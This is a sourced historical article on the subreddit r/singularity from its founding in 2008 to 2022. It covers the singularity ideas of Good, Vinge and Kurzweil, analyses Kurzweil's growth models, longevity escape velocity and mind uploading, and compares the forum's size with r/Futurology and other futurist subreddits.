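# r/singularity from 2008 to 2022: its founding and its years as a small futurist forum

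## The singularity idea and the creation of the subreddit in 2008

r/singularity is a forum on the American discussion website Reddit. Its subject is the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence or accelerating technology changes human life beyond prediction. The forum dates from January 2008, when Reddit first let its users open forums of their own, and for most of the next fifteen years it stayed small: it had about 18,000 subscribers after six years and passed a million only after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The forum of those earlier years belonged to a world of futurist books, mailing lists and conferences, most of it older than Reddit itself.

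### Three ideas under one name

*The Singularity*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Know Your Meme, traces the term to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann. The two had agreed that technology and ways of life were changing ever faster and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". By the time the subreddit opened, people were using the word for at least three separate claims. In September 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI researcher prominent in the movement, sorted the discussion into three schools, which he called Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. LessWrong, a discussion site he later founded, associates them with Ray Kurzweil, Vernor Vinge and I. J. Good respectively.

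Good, a British mathematician, published the earliest of the three arguments in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The argument doesn't depend on a trend line or a particular technology, only on one machine that is good enough at designing machines. It doesn't settle how quickly the improvements would come. If each is harder to find than the last, progress might slow down or level off. Decades later, Yudkowsky's report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* still treated the growth rate of intelligence reinvested in this way as an open problem.

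Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, emphasized the limits of foresight. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first use of the singularity in print. The text that spread the term online came ten years later, when he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and then put the essay on his university web page. Vinge argued that the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence would cause the coming change. He described four ways this could happen: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces that join people closely to machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Whichever came first, people would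 have no working model of what followed, because they would be trying to predict minds better than their own. Vinge did say that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Most newcomers in 2008 had probably come across *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. The book rests on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technological progress is exponential because each advance speeds up the next. From this he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045, when the non-biological intelligence created in a single year would be about a billion times greater than all human intelligence in 2005. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let people keep up with the machines by rebuilding their bodies and extending their brains, until there was little difference between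 human and machine. Kurzweil's readers could expect to take part in the singularity and, if they lived long enough, to avoid death.

These claims loosely support one another, and a person can hold mild forms of all three, but the strict forms conflict. Kurzweil extended his curves sixteen years past the arrival of human-level machines, into a period that Vinge thought nobody could predict. Sixteen years might also be far too long by Good's reasoning, since machines as able as their designers could begin improving one another immediately. The subreddit's name alone therefore doesn't show which singularity its founder had in mind.

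### The movement by 2008

Most of the people who promoted the singularity as a cause came from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. The Extropians were a transhumanist circle, centred on California, that flourished in the 1990s. One of them, Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept. The word later came to mean someone who expects the singularity, thinks it desirable if guided well, and may work to bring it about. Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* of 2000 defined it more strictly, as someone who believes the singularity is a secular event that is possible and good for the world, and who works towards it. Kurzweil's book used a looser definition, a person who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own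 life. Someone who only reads and comments on a web forum could therefore be a singularitarian by Kurzweil's definition but not by Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and at first wanted to hasten the singularity. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned from building powerful AI to making it friendly. In the early 2000s he ran a mailing list, SL4, where much of the technical argument took place. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how extreme a technological future a person could contemplate calmly, and the list was meant for people already at that level. The institute reached a wider public with its Singularity Summits, the first at Stanford University in 2006 and the second in San Francisco in 2007.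 According to Know Your Meme, its website also had a forum and a blog.

Kurzweil's side of the movement was more popular in tone. His site KurzweilAI.net had been running since 2001. Know Your Meme dates the registration of Singularity Hub, a science news blog, to 6 July 2008, and the launch of Future Timeline, a site that chronicled predictions year by year, to 30 October. In September Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University, which opened the next year at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. The subreddit predated all three by at least five months, and no evidence connects it with any of these organisations.

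Outsiders had also noticed the idea, and often mocked it. The novelist Ken MacLeod had already coined the critics' favourite phrase for it, "rapture for nerds". On 28 December 2007, a month before the subreddit appeared, the humour site Something Awful ran a piece titled "The Lie of the Technological Singularity". In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* asked technology experts for their views, and the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker answered, "There is not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity." He added that being able to picture a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible, and gave as examples the domed cities and jet packs imagined in his childhood.

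SL4 expected a good deal of its readers, and editors chose the stories on the news sites. The movement lacked a forum where anyone with an account could post a link and other readers decided how prominent it became.

### Reddit opens to user-made forums

Steve Huffman and Alexis Ohanian launched Reddit in June 2005. Its mechanics have changed little since. Registered users post links or text, other users vote the posts up or down, and comments branch beneath them. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018), a survey of academic work on the site, describes a ranking based on a post's votes and age, so that popular posts rise and newer ones displace them. Users followed forums on particular topics, called subreddits, rather than following other people as they would on Twitter or Facebook.

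For the first two and a half years, Reddit's staff decided which subreddits existed. In *Retracing the evolution of Reddit through post data*, the data analyst Randal Olson measured the share of posts that each subreddit received from 2005 to November 2012. He found only one subreddit before 2006, the catch-all r/reddit.com. The staff then slowly added others, often because users asked for them, including programming, science, politics and gaming. In mid-2007 the catch-all still received about 80 per cent of all posts. A link about Kurzweil would have landed there, or perhaps in r/science, and competed for votes with posts about the presidential campaign.

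On 22 January 2008, Huffman announced several new features, including the "ability for users to create their own reddits" (Reagle, 2025, *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*). Moderators of these forums could remove posts and ban users, which gave them real control over what the forums became.

It is less clear how many people could use the feature that week. VentureBeat, a technology news site, wrote later in 2008 that the January announcement had covered any Reddit user, but reports from the time describe a more limited release. The programmer Simon Willison (2008) noted on 26 January that Reddit was "trialling" custom forums, and that he had set one up for Django, a web-programming framework. *Ruby Gets Its Own Reddit*, a post on the programming blog Ruby Inside, said that "some users" had gained the ability in the past week. Olson's counts also support a limited trial, because the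 number of active subreddits jumped during a beta period, fell sharply when the beta ended, and then climbed without a break once Reddit officially opened the feature. If the trial was limited, whoever made r/singularity in January was probably already a Reddit user with early access, though this is inferred only from the timing.

By the end of 2008, more than two thirds of Reddit's posts were going to forums on particular subjects, and by November 2012 Olson counted as many as 14,000 subreddits active at once. Users could create a forum without showing that its topic had an audience or lacked a forum already. Reagle gives the example of r/ask, which appeared in March 2008 although r/AskReddit had existed since January. When a user asked why there were two, one of the top answers was that "people need their own fiefdom". Reagle notes that most of the new forums ended in inactivity. The existence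 of r/singularity in January 2008 is therefore evidence of one person's interest rather than of a community. Its survival when most new forums went inactive is stronger evidence, but doesn't show how many people were using it.

### The creation date and the missing founder

Know Your Meme dates the forum's creation to 29 January 2008, and the exact date rests on that entry alone. The entry was probably written about four years later, since it counts a Facebook page's followers as of 1 March 2012. It is also careless in places, and gives Vinge's first name as "Vernon". Its footnote for r/singularity only links to the forum. The editors don't explain where they got the date, but they may well have taken it from the subreddit's own page, where Reddit displays each subreddit's age. That would make the date more reliable than the rest of the entry, but it still lacks confirmation from Reddit's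 metadata or an archived page.

The evidence supports a founding date in late January 2008, probably the 29th. That day fits the surrounding events, falling one week after Huffman's announcement, four days after the date Olson gives for r/AskReddit, and three days after Willison's note about Django. The forum is very unlikely to be older than the announcement unless Reddit's own staff created it. An error of a few days would make no substantive difference.

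Know Your Meme describes the forum as covering topics related to the singularity, including artificial intelligence and human enhancement. The subreddit's present description, reproduced in *About r/singularity* on The Hive Index, a directory of online communities, reads "Everything pertaining to the technological singularity and related topics" and gives the same two examples. The resemblance suggests that this wording, or something like it, was in place by 2012, but it is unknown whether it dates from the subreddit's founding. The description does not mention Kurzweil, and its reference to human enhancement fits Vinge's four routes as well as Kurzweil's merger.

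The subreddit's founder and first posts have not been identified, partly because of how Reddit stores its history. Reagle, who set out to reconstruct the origins of several dozen advice forums, found that Reddit's pages have no revision history and that the site offers no search by date. A forum's description and rules are also undated. The list of moderators shows only who runs a forum now, so a founder who has left does not appear on it. When a user deletes an account, the posts stay but the name on them becomes "[deleted]". Medvedev and colleagues report that such items make up around a quarter of the comments and posts in the main research archive.

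That archive was built by Jason Baumgartner, a data scientist who in 2015 released what he advertised as every publicly available Reddit comment. Reddit numbers its posts and comments in sequence, so Baumgartner's software could request them by number, a hundred at a time, and store the results. Gaffney and Matias (2018), in *Caveat emptor, computational social science*, used the same numbering to look for gaps. They found that at most 0.65 per cent of posts and 0.043 per cent of comments up to February 2016 were missing, but the gaps were clustered in time and most erratic in the early years. Medvedev and colleagues estimate that about 80 per cent of posts from before 2008 are missing, as are about 90 per cent of posts from a few months around the turn of 2009 to 2010. They consider the data from January 2008 onwards otherwise fairly consistent.

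The first posts on r/singularity fall just inside the better period, so they may survive. But the second gap falls in the forum's second winter and could remove most of the visible activity of such a small forum. If Reddit users asked for a singularity forum in 2007, as others did for other subjects, their request would be in the worst part of the archive.

Reagle recovered the first four posts of r/AskReddit from the data dumps, including a test message and a "Star Wars" guide to the presidential candidates, and interviewed founders and moderators to fill in what the dumps left out. A similar search might recover the first posts of r/singularity, but nobody is known to have done one. Even if it succeeded, there would be some doubt about who created the subreddit, since the first person to post may not have been its creator.

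The work has also become harder. Reddit restricted access to its data in 2023, which shut down Pushshift, the service that many researchers had relied on; it later returned for moderators only. In August 2025, Reddit barred the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine from storing anything beyond Reddit's homepage, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reddit says its blocking the Internet Archive to stop sneaky AI scrapers* (2025). The block was still in force in April 2026, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). It applies to new copies, so an old capture of r/singularity from 2008 could still settle the date, and perhaps name a moderator, but Reagle found the Wayback Machine's coverage of early subreddit pages sparse.

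## What members discussed: exponential trends, longer lives and mind uploading

The Hive Index now lists r/singularity only under AI and AI tools, although the forum's description also names human enhancement. That listing describes the forum in the 2020s, when it had millions of members. Nobody is known to have counted the topics of its threads from 2008 to 2022. Evidence about the early discussion comes mostly from members' later recollections and from the books and essays they remember reading.

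Probably in early 2023, a member called yottawa asked the others how they had first learned of the singularity. About two dozen people answered. Nine mentioned Kurzweil or his books, and most of them dated this to between 2000 and 2014. One named Vinge's novels, and nobody named Good or Yudkowsky. Others had found the idea through an Isaac Asimov story, the film *Waking Life* or the strategy guide to a computer game, and only one credited the subreddit. Some were recalling events from twenty years earlier, and all were still posting in 2023, so the answers leave out anyone who had lost interest by then. The answers suggest that Kurzweil was the author members were most likely to have read in common, but they don't show that members agreed with him.

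His argument about exponential trends also supported the forum's other two themes, because he expected the same acceleration to lengthen lives and make brains readable.

### The law of accelerating returns

People tend to assume that the future will change at the pace they have recently known, which Kurzweil (2001) called the "intuitive linear" view. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* contrasts this view with a simple mathematical model of computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, because better knowledge makes better machines, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better machines help engineers learn faster. Together, these assumptions give dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant. Knowledge therefore grows faster as it accumulates, increasing exponentially and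 doubling at fixed intervals.

Kurzweil then added spending on computers, which was itself growing exponentially. This made the growth rate rise exponentially too, producing a "double exponential". (The formula he printed for this step simplifies to an exponential of time squared, which grows more slowly, but his equations do yield a double exponential.) As evidence, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. By his reckoning, the computing speed a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

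The model's results depend heavily on its assumption about returns. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a more general equation, dX/dt = gX^φ, in which the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Knowledge grows exponentially when φ is 1, more slowly when φ is below 1, and to infinity in a finite time when φ is above 1. Kurzweil thought his assumption conservative, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. But we can't infer the value of φ for medicine or neuroscience from a good fit to the history of computers. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) called Kurzweil a master of producing such plots and warned readers to be wary of how he selected the data.

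Kurzweil used these trends to estimate that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, which became his most quoted figure. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times and the tenth at 1,024 times, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. This calculation applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. A rate that rises smoothly gives about 14,800 years. *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a post on the Extropians' mailing list, gets close to 20,000 with growth of 7.25 per cent a year, which doubles the rate about every nine and a half years.

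The computer scientist Ed Felten at first found the figure plausible, then worked backwards from it in *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre. Anything that has always doubled every ten years gains as much in the latest decade as in all the time before. Humanity would therefore have progressed as much between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years up to 1992, which Felten thought impossible on any reasonable definition of progress. Kurzweil's belief that doublings took longer in the past partly answers this objection. By his figures, the whole twentieth century equalled 20 to 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Even so, if the rate doubled during the 1990s, about a third of the century's progress would have happened in that decade. It is hard to see how anyone could settle the matter, because progress as a whole, unlike calculations per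 second, has no unit.

### Why an exponential never becomes infinite

The word "singularity" suggests that something becomes infinite, but Kurzweil's exponential curves stay finite because they double only a finite number of times by any given date. A quantity can become infinite on a particular day only if its doublings speed up enough for infinitely many to fit into a limited time. This happens when the growth rate is proportional to the square of the quantity, dx/dt = kx². The solution, x = 1/(k(T − t)), is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at time T, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

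Hutter quotes an argument of this kind that Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once computers do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the computers now run twice as fast, and the next takes six months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all of them happen within four years.

It is easy to mistake one kind of growth for the other. In his article *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil wrote that the world would make another "20 years" of progress in the 14 years to 2014, then as much again in only seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, continued the series by halving it and objected that it soon becomes absurd, since the fifteenth block of "20 years" would take about seven hours. But a series that halves at every step is hyperbolic. A rate that doubles every decade gives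 different numbers:

| Block of "20 years" of progress | Years it takes if the rate doubles every decade | Years it takes if each block halves the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5 | 14 |
| Second | 6.6 | 7 |
| Third | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Fourth | 3.4 | 1.75 |
| All blocks together | no limit | 28 |

In Bess's reading, progress becomes infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil assumes that the blocks of time shrink slowly enough for their total length to have no limit, so progress never becomes infinite. Bess's objection therefore doesn't apply to the law itself, though a rate of change a thousand times that of 2000 is still hard to picture.

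A separate dispute is whether anything real grows hyperbolically. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity and thought that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments, pointing out that population growth had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 per cent. Christiano has the stronger historical argument, but the same history shows how such growth can end. World population was following a hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinity around 2026, but, as *singularity as phase transition* (2011) notes, falling fertility broke the trend long before then.

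Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite, and by the singularity he meant change so rapid that people without enhanced brains could not follow it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that some kinds of growth are faster than exponential but never become infinite. Kurzweil's double exponential is one of them.

### Technologies that level off

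A more damaging objection is that individual technologies stop improving. Sandberg describes this pattern with a logistic equation, in which growth looks exponential at first and then slows towards a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. The early part of the curve gives little indication of when growth will slow.

Kurzweil accepted this for any one technology. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he argued that a new method takes over as the old one nears its limit, and that successive S-curves together form one long exponential. Computing had passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Transistors already had a market in portable radios by the time engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

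Four successful handovers make a fifth believable, but they don't guarantee one, and they are even weaker evidence about fields that have never had any. Kurzweil also held that an evolving technology doesn't run out of resources as rabbits in a new habitat do, because each stage supplies better tools for the next, and that physical limits would not matter in this century. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains room only as the cube of time, so its use of resources can't grow exponentially for ever, although knowledge may not face the same limit. In his 2008 blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson granted that Kurzweil knew every exponential levels off eventually, but disagreed with him about what happens before then. Aaronson saw progress in transport and energy slowing down, and thought that war, greed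 and environmental damage might stop the curves well short of any physical limit.

### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil thought human life expectancy followed the same sort of curve. In an essay reissued in *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), a selection for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that life expectancy had risen by a few days a year in the eighteenth century and a few weeks a year in the nineteenth, and was now rising by more than a hundred days a year. He thought that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year.

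Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. Take someone aged 60 who can expect 25 more years. Each passing year uses up one of them. If medicine adds back 0.3 of a year annually, they have 18 years left at 70. If it adds 1.2 years, they have 27. The annual gain can start small and still be enough if it grows. Suppose it starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.05 each year. It reaches a full year after 14 years, when the same person still has nearly 20 years left, and from then on their remaining life expectancy increases. Someone who started with only five years left would run out in the twelfth year.

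This explains the urgency in Kurzweil's writing about health. He thought his generation was "right on the edge" and should look after its health by ordinary means until better treatments came. Aaronson mentions that Kurzweil was famous for taking hundreds of supplements a day. Escape velocity would not make anyone immortal, since life expectancy is an average and accidents would still kill people.

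Aubrey de Grey, the British gerontologist who did most to popularise the idea, based his case on repairing the body rather than on trend lines. In his view, ageing is the build-up of several kinds of damage in cells and tissues. He argued that doctors need not stop the processes that cause this damage if they can periodically repair enough of it, and that a first, partial round of repairs would keep patients alive for a better second round. Many biologists of ageing replied that nobody had shown his proposed repairs to extend any animal's life, and that listing the kinds of damage was far from having a treatment.

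Kurzweil's own forecast failed. The essay gives his age as 53, which dates it to about 2001, so the threshold was due around 2011. Life expectancy in rich countries was then still rising by a few months a year at most. His historical series also makes the trend look stronger than it was for older adults, because much of the early gain came from saving infants and children. That raises life expectancy at birth but gives a 60-year-old far less extra time.

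Cryonics, the freezing of a body or brain at death in the hope of later revival, was an option for those who might die too soon. Aaronson wrote in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that many singularitarians had signed up for it so that some future intelligence might use the information in their brains to bring them back.

### Copying a mind

Recovering a person from the information in a brain amounts to mind uploading. Singularity Weblog's *Mind Uploading and Identity* called the idea commonplace in singularity discussions. A 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the work into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model and running the model on a computer.

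Kurzweil's 2001 essay describes several ways to scan a brain. The most direct is to freeze it just before or after death, cut it into very thin slices and record every neuron, connection and chemical concentration. Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon University was planning to scan a mouse's nervous system this way, at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres. Kurzweil expected that by 2030, robots the size of blood cells would be able to travel through the capillaries of a living brain and scan it from inside.

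To turn a detailed brain scan into a working model, researchers would have to work out from it how strongly each connection acts and how each type of cell responds to its inputs. Kurzweil thought this manageable partly because the human genome compresses to about 23 million bytes, so the instructions for growing a brain can't be very long. That may encourage someone who wants to build an artificial mind, but it does little to help a person who wants to be copied, because adults differ largely in wiring that experience has shaped. Kurzweil himself estimated that the finished brain is a million times as complex as the genome.

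For the simulation, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by about 2023. The estimate assumes that nothing smaller than the connections needs to be simulated. If chemical events inside each cell matter too, the number could be far larger. Kurzweil replied that because computing power grows exponentially, even a large error would shift the date by only a few years.

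Kurzweil left open whether a successfully uploaded mind would be the same person as the original. He reasoned that because the atoms in his body are constantly replaced, what lasts must be the pattern. But somebody could copy that pattern while he slept, and if they told him in the morning that his old body was no longer needed, he might "beg to differ". The copy would have his memories but would be somebody else, so destroying the original would end his life. He then imagined surgeons replacing his brain a little at a time. The end result would be the same as copying him and destroying the original, so that should end his life as well. Yet nature already replaces him bit by bit, and he seems to survive it.

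One way to avoid the problem is to deny that the two procedures are equivalent. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) distinguishes gradual replacement from scanning a brain and loading the result into a computer. Someone who thinks survival requires an unbroken process could accept gradual replacement but refuse scanning, even if both produced identical machines. Those who think only the pattern matters have no reason to prefer either, but they must explain what happens when there are two copies.

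Hauskeller (2012), in *Some Philosophical Assumptions of Mind-Uploading*, saw little reason to suppose that an exact functional copy of a brain would have similar experiences, or any at all. Better scanning can't settle the question, because a copy that behaved exactly like the original would claim to be conscious whether or not it was. Kurzweil conceded that no instrument could test for consciousness without built-in philosophical assumptions. He predicted only that people would come to accept such machines as conscious.

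### Dates, and the comparison with religion

Late in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, members of the forum predicted dates for AGI or the singularity ranging from about 2026 to the end of the century, and one answered "never". Several had recently shortened their forecasts because AI was improving so quickly. One had moved from 2040 to about 2033, and another from 2045 to 2030. One doubter thought his debit card was more likely to expire first. Some mainly wanted virtual reality indistinguishable from life, and others wanted a cure for ageing. Only a handful of members volunteered these dates, and they did so at an excited moment, so their forecasts can't be taken as the forum's opinion at the time, let alone during its first decade.

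Kurzweil has hardly changed his dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that he still gives 2029 for a machine that can match people at everything and 2045 for the singularity. At the end of 2026, the first date is about three years away. AI systems can't yet do everything that people can, but they already do a great deal of expert intellectual work, so the date looks much less eccentric than it did in 2008.

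Critics compared belief in the singularity to religion because it promised a date, an end to suffering and eternal life. Aaronson wrote of the "Rapture of the Nerds" and a "Singulatarian religion", though he thought the idea was compatible with the known laws of physics and not too silly to deserve an answer. One of his commenters was harsher, saying that Kurzweil saw exponential growth "like the Blessed Virgin in a grilled-cheese sandwich". Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia.

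Yudkowsky replied in the same comments. He considered Kurzweil's trend lines useless for predicting when AI would arrive, but he argued that Aaronson had mistaken ignorance for knowledge. Not knowing how to build an AI makes the task feel remote, he said, but heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years away when it was five years away. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, argued that Yudkowsky was reducing the hope of a good outcome to precisely stated technical problems. These replies answer the charge that singularitarians held their beliefs on faith. They don't address the resemblance between singularitarian and religious hopes, but that resemblance can't show whether the predictions are true. Kurzweil's forecasts can be checked because they have dates, and his forecast about life expectancy turned out to be wrong.

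The anthropologist Beth Singler studied these hopes through fieldwork. *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* compares the optimism at a transhumanist event with the despair in an online community, LessWrong, and finds anxiety in both. The event was a two-day conference of about sixty people, mostly young men, at a British university, where one speaker wanted technology to phase out suffering. Singler's fieldwork did not cover r/singularity, and LessWrong probably doesn't represent it well. LessWrong was known for long technical arguments and a fear of badly designed AI, while members of r/singularity mostly remembered arriving through Kurzweil, films and science fiction. Members of r/singularity did know the comparison with religious prophecy. When they discussed dates for the singularity in late 2022, one of them quoted the Gospel verse about the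 day and hour that no one knows.

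## Growth to 2022 and the larger futurist forums on Reddit

By the end of 2021, r/singularity had roughly 139,000 subscribers, an estimate made by adding up yearly gains. About two in three of them had joined within the previous three years. In early 2014 it had exactly 17,995 subscribers, and r/Futurology, a forum four years younger, had more than seven times as many.

### The forums in early 2014

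The exact count comes from a Princeton computer-science course file listing the 10,000 largest subreddits and their subscriber counts. The file is undated, but it includes a forum about Twitch Plays Pokémon, a video game that thousands of people began playing together online on 12 February 2014, and its figure for r/Futurology is well below the one a reporter gave in mid-April. It therefore dates from about February 2014, six years after r/singularity opened.

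| Subreddit | Subscribers, about February 2014 |
|---|---|
| r/Futurology | 137,142 |
| r/collapse | 32,885 |
| r/MachineLearning | 21,074 |
| r/singularity | 17,995 |
| r/Transhuman | 13,981 |
| r/artificial | 12,411 |
| r/transhumanism | 9,552 |

r/singularity was about as popular as the forums for Kindle owners and for renewable energy. It was larger than either of the transhumanist forums but smaller than the two combined, and there is no record of how many people belonged to all three. AI was still a small subject on Reddit. Even r/MachineLearning, which covered the technical field itself, was only slightly larger than r/singularity. The forum about the collapse of civilisation had nearly twice as many subscribers as the one about the singularity.

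### How r/Futurology grew so large

Reddit made r/Futurology a default subreddit in May 2014, so every new account joined it automatically. This change can't explain the gap in the table, because the file dates from about three months earlier.

The gap had opened by the summer of 2012, when r/Futurology was only a few months old. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Luke is doing an AMA on Reddit* (Spurlock, 2012) recalled that r/Futurology had about 6,000 subscribers a few months earlier and had recently tripled in size. Much of the increase had come within a week or two, after one of its discussions was featured on r/bestof, a default forum that showcased good threads from elsewhere on Reddit. If the commenter remembered correctly, r/Futurology already had about 18,000 subscribers, a size that r/singularity took six years to reach. r/Futurology then added about 6,600 a month until the date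 of the file, while r/singularity gained about 8,000 in all of 2013.

Its subject was also much broader. The sidebar of r/Futurology now sorts posts into fifteen categories, with AI as just one alongside others such as energy, transport, medicine, space and politics. *Glossary of Futurology* (mind_bomber, 2015), which a member curated mostly from words used in the forum's threads, defines friendly AI, cryonics and existential risk, but also basic income, graphene, online courses and competitive video gaming. Readers could enjoy most of this without expecting a singularity or knowing what one was.

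The most popular posts were even easier to read. In April 2014, Alfonso found in *Meet Reddit’s newest ‘front page’ community, r/futurology* that eight of r/Futurology's ten highest-rated posts were illustrated summaries of the week's science news, all by a user called sourcecode12. One reader described going through them over coffee on Sunday mornings. Pictures that people can take in at a glance collect votes quickly, and Reddit shows posts with many votes to people who have never visited the forum. This probably explains r/Futurology's growth better than anything its moderators did, though nobody has measured the effect.

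Moderation probably mattered more to Reddit's administrators. In April 2014, users discovered that r/technology, a default forum with more than five million subscribers and only about ten moderators, was automatically removing posts with words such as "NSA" and "Bitcoin" in their titles. The administrators took away its default status. By then r/Futurology had 163,000 subscribers and 28 moderators. Alfonso quotes a thread in which r/Futurology's founder, Xenophon1, asked for new moderators and said the team had voted on every deletion and ban until the forum passed 100,000 subscribers, and still voted on difficult cases. The dispute may also have brought readers to r/Futurology, since its second most popular post was about r/technology's ban on headlines mentioning Tesla.

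The promotion came on 7 May as part of an expansion from 25 to 50 defaults, according to *Virality trends in reddit's default subreddits* (Olson, 2014). That week the Daily Dot, a news site about internet culture, printed the list, which includes forums for history, philosophy, space and personal finance, but not r/singularity. The list describes r/Futurology as a place for "evidence-based speculation", whereas the description Alfonso quoted three weeks earlier said only "speculation". The moderators may have tightened the wording because they expected a much larger audience.

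Subscriber counts in the Princeton file give an idea of how much default status helped a forum grow. The default r/technology had 4.7 million subscribers, while r/tech, which covered much the same subject, had 10,485. The smallest of the forums that Reddit had made defaults the previous summer, r/television, had 1.38 million. The largest forum that had never been a default, r/LifeProTips, had about half as many as r/television.

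Many Reddit users thought the extra subscribers did more harm than good. O'Neill's *Does Reddit’s front page ruin good communities?* described their fear of "death by default", in which a large influx of newcomers crowds out good discussion with repetitive posts. r/singularity avoided that influx, and everyone who subscribed to it in those years had chosen to.

### What a subscriber count measures

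A subscriber is an account that has joined a forum and hasn't left it. People who lose interest often don't unsubscribe, because a quiet forum takes up no space in their feed. ARRG, a research group at the University of Alabama, compared subscribers with comments on the 20 largest subreddits from 2012 to 2020. Subscribers and comments rose together on r/worldnews. Comments levelled off on r/todayilearned while subscribers kept increasing, and comments eventually fell on r/videos.

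r/singularity and r/Futurology also show how far size and activity can diverge. *Exploratory Data Analysis*, a student project, counted their comments from June 2023 to July 2024. r/singularity had 1.17 million and r/Futurology 0.90 million, although r/Futurology had many times more subscribers after its three years as a default. The average post on r/Futurology scored nearly four times as many points, so it still had a large audience that voted without writing. These figures come from after ChatGPT's release and can't tell us which forum was busier in 2014. Nobody seems to have published comment counts for r/singularity before 2022, so its subscriber totals show how many people had ever been interested enough to join, not how many were taking part.

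### Ties between the forums

In August 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, invited questions from Reddit users on r/Futurology rather than on the older r/singularity. He told readers that he had made r/Futurology's header image for the cover of his e-book *Facing the Singularity*. An announcement on Reddit's front page helped the session draw more than 2,100 comments.

Many of the questions would have suited r/singularity equally well. A healthy man in his early thirties asked for the odds that he would live to see a singularity and escape death. Muehlhauser put them at perhaps 30 per cent, but warned that the singularity would by default go very badly for humans, because it is hard to specify what people want in precise mathematics. Others asked whether people would still have meaningful work and how long they would have to wait for sex robots. People curious about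 the singularity could evidently discuss it with a much larger audience on r/Futurology, which may help to explain why r/singularity grew so slowly.

LessWrong's members read the session with some dismay. One saw a "huge inferential distance" between LessWrong and its "fellow futurologists", meaning that the two groups lacked the shared background needed to follow each other's arguments. Another replied that the front-page announcement and the surge from r/bestof had brought in many newcomers, so the questions may not have reflected r/Futurology's regular members. The distance was still there three years later, in 2015, when mind_bomber posted the r/Futurology glossary on LessWrong. He was new to the site, and his score from other users' votes was so low that he thought it was stopping him from editing his own post.

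The transhumanist forums had closer links with Kurzweil's side of the movement. r/Transhuman used "The singularity is near" as its motto, and its sidebar recommended Singularity Hub, LessWrong and Kurzweil's news site. The sidebar also directed members to r/Futurology's chat channel. It credits a user called Deku-Shrub with compiling its list of chat groups, and someone with the same name is an author of *LessWrong Presence on Reddit*, a guide to related subreddits. If they are the same person, at least one volunteer worked across all three communities.

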